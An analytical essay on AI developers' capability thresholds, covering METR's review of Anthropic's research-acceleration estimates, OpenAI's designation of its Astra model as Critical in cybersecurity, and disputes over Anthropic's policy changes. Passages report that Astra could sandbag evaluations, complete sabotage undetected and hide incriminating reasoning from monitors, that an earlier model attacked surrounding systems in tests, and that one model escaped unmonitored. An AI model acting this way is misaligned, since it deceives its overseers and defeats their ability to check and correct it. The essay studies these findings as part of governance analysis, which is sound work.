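Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to judge than the weapons thresholds because it depends on whether automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Someone therefore has to measure the current pace, choose a past one and work out what caused the difference.

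Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its wording and framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion of very low risk based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

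The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its public version gave the speed-up from AI as less than twofold. The private version had a central estimate just under 2 and an indicator that implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

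The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any available measurement. For example, METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, which covers the period to October, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines scores from many tests. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, the index had been rising by 15 points a year and rose by 29 points a year after October 2025. The second rate is about 1.9 times the first. If both figures are rounded to the nearest point, the exact ratio could be anything from 1.84 to 2.03, so rounding alone could move the result across the threshold.

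METR's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look bigger than it was.

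The cause is just as hard to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether that meets the threshold depends on whether AI has to explain all of the doubling or only most of it.

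In informal polls, staff gave a much larger number, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra shows how this could fit with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra thinks the figure today might be about ten, because each further improvement is harder to find than the last. A twelvefold speed-up at individual tasks is therefore no evidence that the overall pace has much more than doubled, and the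 estimate is too rough to confirm that it has doubled.

In its review of the August report, METR said it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that they had. METR also agreed that the risk from those models was low. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which a company should reach while the risk is still low. According to the Korean summary, METR also thought the public report understated the evidence for acceleration.

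METR's evidence was also limited. Its staff worked from internal records and about fifteen interviews, and did not try the unreleased models themselves. They disagreed somewhat. Most thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but the team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it allocated its computing power. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but this was her own opinion, and she had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted version.

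Further analysis was unlikely to show whether the true figure in July was 1.97 or 2.03. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the difference would hardly have mattered, because the company would have had to show that its models were far enough below the threshold, which it could not have done given its own private estimate. A developer could keep the threshold of 2 and still avoid this argument by naming the index and baseline period in advance and treating any estimate whose interval includes 2 as a crossing.

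### What it costs to act on "cannot rule out"

A rule like that resolves inconclusive results by giving them the same response as a crossing. It will also apply that response to many harmless models. If the company with the 50 percent threshold holds a model unless the whole 95 percent interval is below 50 percent, a model can pass at most 9 of 30 tasks, or 133 of 300, without being held.

| Model's true pass rate | Chance of a hold with 30 tasks | Chance of a hold with 300 tasks |
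|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 percent | Almost none |
| 30 percent | 41 percent | Almost none |
| 40 percent | 82 percent | 6 percent |
| 50 percent (at the threshold) | 98 percent | 97 percent |

Both tests catch nearly every model at the threshold. But if a company tests twenty models on 30 tasks each, and nineteen of them have a true pass rate of 30 percent, it should expect to hold about eight of the nineteen unnecessarily. With 300 tasks each, it would hold almost none of them. The rule therefore rewards a company for testing more thoroughly. This is a considerable advantage over a rule that requires proof of danger, because a company can satisfy that rule by testing badly.

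Whether the false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much the response costs. By the earlier break-even calculation for holds, with the same $100 billion harm, filters that cost $10 million are worth adding if the probability of danger is above 0.01 percent, so being unable to rule out danger is reason enough to add them. A year's pause that costs $10 billion needs a probability above 10 percent, and an inconclusive test may not support a figure that high. A company could therefore sensibly add filters as soon as a test is inconclusive but wait for more evidence before a long pause, as long as it specifies that evidence in its plan beforehand.

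Adding tasks removes only the statistical false alarms. Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. Somebody has to decide how strong the evidence of safety must be, and the dispute shifts from whether a model is dangerous to whether the company has ruled the danger out. That is still an improvement, because the company has to produce the evidence and loses the dispute if it has none. But the survey in Anthropic's February report shows how weak a company's evidence can look to an outsider.

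The rule may also become less useful over time. Once Anthropic could no longer rule out the weapons capability for Claude Opus 4, it was unlikely to be able to rule it out for any more capable model. From then on, people learned nothing new when a stronger model triggered the rule. This hardly matters if the response is a permanent set of filters, but it matters much more if the response is meant to make people stop and think, because staff who have seen every release trigger the rule, with no visible harm afterwards, will come to treat the trigger as routine.

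Anthropic's weapons filters give mixed evidence about this. The company has kept them for more than a year, although it never proved the danger they guard against. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in which the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors. An ordinary engineering oversight could explain the lapse just as well as fading attention could, so it might have happened even if everyone had been sure of the danger.

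A company can keep alarms from losing their effect as quickly by attaching a task to each one, such as a better test with a date and a named person responsible. But as the laboratory trial shows, the better test may also be inconclusive, or its results may apply to a model the company has already replaced. The precaution then has to stay in place on the original evidence, so the company should choose one it can maintain for years.

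## Do developers carry out the response once a threshold is reached?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that they reached a threshold for which they had published a response, so outsiders can compare what each company promised with what it did. Neither case clearly shows whether developers keep such promises, because OpenAI was already tightening its training for another reason when it got its evaluation result, and Anthropic had dropped the most demanding part of its promise months earlier.

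### OpenAI's Astra model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

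In April 2025, OpenAI had no such standard, and none of its models needed one. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while such a model was in development. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing the standard, but it would then have to meet that standard as it continued working on the model.

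On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control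 of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

This evidence was much clearer than the 2025 biology results, because evaluators can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine, which is close to the harm they worry about.

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and let the rest continue. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement and two days after the Critical designation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a release first to a limited set of organisations and within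 days to paying users. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest hacking abilities.

### Which steps followed from the test

The Hugging Face incident came before the evaluation result and explains much of the slowdown. OpenAI's own statements give these causes:

| Step | Cause |
|---|---|
| Pausing research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
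| Two-week pause in some frontier training | Both events in the August statement; the incident in the September one |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both events |
| Pausing Astra work that lacked the stricter controls | The evaluation |
| Monitoring all of Astra's work with tools | The evaluation |
| Stronger misuse safeguards and restricted access to hacking abilities | Mainly the evaluation |
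| Rewriting the Preparedness Framework | Both events |

The second row matters most because people who cite Astra as proof that thresholds can stop training usually mean the two-week pause. OpenAI did not say when the pause began. If it began by 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident, it ended by 4 August, before the evaluation result existed; a later start would mean the pause overlapped with the result. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also links the pause to the incident.

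The incident exposed a gap in the framework's thresholds. Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for any model at least as capable as Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

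Nobody can tell what OpenAI would have done about Astra without the incident. When the evaluation result arrived, OpenAI's engineers were probably already building some of the isolation and monitoring that a Critical model would need, so the company gave up less by partially halting than it otherwise would have.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

Read strictly, the framework required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until the company had a Critical standard. But on 18 August OpenAI was still putting stronger security requirements into practice and was running some Astra training that met them.

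OpenAI can answer that the halt applied to a model that had reached the Critical level, and that until 1 September it knew only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI's framework had no rule like the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which treated a threshold as crossed if Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached it. For models that OpenAI only forecast would reach Critical, the framework required additional safeguards during development, and OpenAI added them. OpenAI could also say that the stricter controls of 7 August were the start of the missing standard.

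The wording supports either reading. A halt "until we have specified safeguards" could last only a few hours if the company specified them quickly, and the framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that the specification was good enough.

The standard was vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, pointed out that safeguards which "sufficiently minimize" risk would be necessary and enough at any dangerous capability level, so readers learn very little from the phrase about the High level in particular. OpenAI used almost the same words in September 2026 to explain why it could release a Critical model.

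Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Under the framework, OpenAI sets a pass mark for each safeguard, but its announcement gives only the scores. A reader therefore cannot tell whether 91.5 percent was comfortably above the pass mark or whether OpenAI chose the pass mark after seeing the score. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI has other layers behind the refusals, including filters and stricter treatment of risky accounts, so the real chance of getting useful help should be lower.

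OpenAI also relied on monitoring the model's written reasoning, and two days later it reported a weakness in that monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. In one simulated test environment, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

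That is a reasonable defense if Astra behaves in use as it does in tests. But OpenAI had described monitoring as a second safeguard for cases where alignment fails, and it protects less if the model can evade it in those cases. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding on release day.

OpenAI made the textual changes in a different order than it had expected in 2025. It announced the framework rewrite eleven days after it first reported that Astra might be Critical, and it designated the model using essentially the 2025 definition. Its guidelines on safety cases for training came out on 28 September, after the release.

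### Anthropic's finding about models it had not built

By the time Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research, the threshold did not require an automatic pause. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, subject to the conditions described earlier, so a forecast can be enough. Zinner explains that forecasts matter because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is finished.

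Anthropic's immediate obligations were modest. It had to report on its plans for this threshold, such as recording all critical AI development. It had finished one of them, improving internal red-teaming, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. Its firm duty to delay applied only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

The policy left open whether Anthropic should otherwise slow down, by how much, and what would allow it to speed up again. The compulsory outside review applies when a Risk Report covers a model that is past the threshold, but Anthropic's finding was a forecast about models that did not yet exist. The company could therefore declare the threshold met without having to undergo that review until a later report. The promise about competitors applies sooner, because it also covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop.

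Anthropic disclosed its finding in stages by revising one paragraph of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, relying partly on what it expected of future models, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

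The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was probably below the threshold. The company also wrote in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety, that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

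Outsiders can't easily check the forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material that its redactions kept METR from publishing. A threshold that a company can meet by forecast gives an earlier warning than one based on measurements, but readers have to trust the company more.

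Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. The clearest action came on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

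News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a pause in release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Amodei, as quoted, was discussing pretraining. Delaying pretraining postpones any release that would have followed, but does not hold back a model that already exists.

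Amodei called the delay proactive and did not mention the threshold in that passage, so it is unclear whether the delay was a response to the threshold. The timing fits that explanation, and so does the purpose, since Anthropic's plans for the threshold concern security and alignment. The policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in such a situation, so either delaying or continuing would have been consistent with it.

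The delay counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the original filing, that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace its development unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay that Amodei called very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but that is an estimate of the effect on safety, not of what Anthropic gave up. The company may have given up a good deal for a small gain in safety.

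Anthropic has not changed its policy since the finding. The July rewording had made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic still declared that it had been met.

### A security standard narrowed eight days before use

The third case is smaller, but its timing is more awkward. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in its Level 3 security standard by specifying that the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated the Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

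Anthropic treated the change as a matter of scope. Karnofsky's later remark that stopping such insiders was unrealistic supplies a practical reason for it.

If the standard had still covered those insiders on 22 May, and Karnofsky is right that nobody could have met it by then, Anthropic would not have had its Level 3 safeguards ready. Under its own rules, it would have had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance or restrict the model. The change may therefore have determined whether Anthropic could release Opus 4 on schedule while fully complying with those rules.

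Anthropic can fairly say that it followed its procedure for changing the policy, and that somebody had to resolve the ambiguity. But Karnofsky's reason was about what Anthropic could build in time, not about whether insiders had become less dangerous. If a model can help with biological weapons, an employee who steals its weights does as much harm as an outsider who steals them.

Anthropic would have done better to keep insiders in the standard, activate everything else, and report that it did not yet meet the insider requirement. It would then have had a published shortfall and a reason to close it, neither of which it had after changing the standard.

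### How much a handful of cases can show

Even if we generously assume that the companies kept their word in all three cases, and that the cases were a fair sample, a developer that broke such promises 63 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of keeping three in a row (0.37³). To lower this upper limit on the rate of broken promises to 10 percent, outsiders would need to see 29 promises kept in a row.

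The sample is probably not representative either. Outsiders usually learn that a model has reached a threshold because the company announces it. If a company skips a test, or argues that its model falls just short, outsiders have no case to count. If companies announced a crossing only when they had safeguards ready, their public record would look perfect no matter how many other crossings they had ignored.

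Most of the evidence also comes from the company whose conduct is at issue. OpenAI ran most of the tests on Astra that it described, specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Some disclosures deserve more trust because the company had little to gain from making them. OpenAI reported that Astra could evade its monitors, and Anthropic told investors that it had missed an acceleration in its own research. Anthropic also faces greater legal liability for false statements in a prospectus than in a blog post.

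Subject to those limits, the cases show that a developer will sometimes accept several weeks of delay and noticeable computing costs when it thinks a model is dangerous. No company in these cases held back a model for many months because a threshold required it. Anthropic's earlier policy might eventually have led to such a delay, but the company withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had to keep it.

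### Did the February rewrite break a promise?

Critics of that withdrawal rely on what Anthropic's staff said about the policy as well as on its text. For years, people had complained that Anthropic once promised not to advance AI capabilities, though many employees disputed this. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defense of the rewrite, one critic recalls that in almost every conversation about the complaint, employees contrasted any such vague promise with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that Anthropic should be held accountable for.

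Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. After the November finding, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) repeated the complaint, accusing Anthropic of abandoning its promises to pause unsafe development and of removing key tripwires for AI that improves itself. The second charge needs qualifying. Anthropic still has a threshold for automated research, and had declared it met eight days before the statement came out, but it had removed most of the consequences that would automatically follow from meeting it.

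The policy's text supports Anthropic's defenders. Williams and Freund describe the original commitment as a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. No such pause was due in February 2026. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the new version with its reasons. The critic who recalled the conversations with staff made an exception for Karnofsky, and thought his comments had been clear and consistent over time. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report on if-then commitments.

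The two sides are partly talking about different promises. Anthropic did not break its written promise, which included a procedure for changing it that the company used. But employees who told people they could count on the pause were also promising that Anthropic would not use that procedure to remove the pause. If the critics' recollections are accurate, the company did not do what those employees had led people to expect.

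It is harder to say whether those people were entitled to rely on the commitment to pause. American courts sometimes enforce an informal promise because somebody reasonably relied on it. A careful reader could have found the amendment clause in the public text, but people who ask a company's staff how seriously to take a document usually do so because they can't tell from the document alone. A person who took a job at Anthropic partly because of the commitment could not undo that decision in February.

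Anthropic has also lost credibility by making the change. Mowshowitz read the exact wording of version 3 less closely than he normally would for a new policy because, he explains, its design relies on flexibility. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. If other close readers react the same way, Anthropic will find it harder to reassure people with its next written promise, even one it intends to keep.

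### Retroactive commitments

Many of these disputes arise because a company has to apply its policy to a situation that the policy's writers did not foresee. One proposal is for companies to honour retroactive commitments. When an old policy does not cover a case or no longer fits it, the company asks what the writers would have promised if they had thought of the case, and then acts as if they had made that promise. Aristotle similarly thought that when a general law does not fit a case, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it.

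The earlier authors' views matter because a company's incentives change once it has to keep its promise. Suppose a believable promise to hold back a dangerous model would bring a company $300 million in trust and recruits, with a one in ten chance that the company would have to hold back a model at a cost of $2 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, so the promise is worth making. Once the dangerous model exists, the company has already received the $300 million benefit and faces the full $2 billion cost. Its managers will then see good reasons to break the promise. Asking what the earlier authors would have said returns managers to the calculation from before anyone knew the result.

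The company in the example gained $300 million because people believed it, and nobody can believe a promise that was never written. A company can solve this by announcing beforehand how it will handle unforeseen cases. If it declares that it will treat them as the people who wrote its commitments would have wanted, and names who will decide what that is, staff and governments have something to rely on even though they don't know which cases will arise.

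The company also has to decide how much the imagined authors know. If they know everything today's managers know, including the launch date and the revenue at stake, they may reach the same conclusion. But they will repeat a rule that no longer makes sense if they know nothing that happened after they wrote the policy. A sensible compromise is to tell them about the test result, the available safeguards and the general state of competition, but not how much the company would gain from a favorable answer.

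For Astra, the exercise would probably have supported much of what OpenAI did. The 2025 framework called for extreme caution with any model forecast to reach the Critical level, so its writers would surely have wanted stronger controls once OpenAI could not rule that level out. They might also have insisted on writing the Critical standard before training resumed. For the Level 3 change, somebody would have had to ask whether the standard was meant to include insiders, and a company that wanted to release a model within eight days was badly placed to answer.

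Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the hardest test of whether developers carry out the responses they commit to. The escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal comes close to addressing this case. If Anthropic had already adopted a similar clause, it could have dropped the pause once its safeguards fell short, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3 of the policy keeps part of this requirement through the admissions Anthropic must make in its Risk Reports.

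Others who supported the first policy expected the safeguards to change but the promise to pause to remain, so they would give a different answer. A company can therefore get the answer it wants by choosing which of these people to imagine. It would do better to record the purpose of each commitment when writing it, and to have an outside reviewer ask several of the original authors separately about the new case. The first of these policies is only three years old, so a reviewer can still ask people who worked on it.
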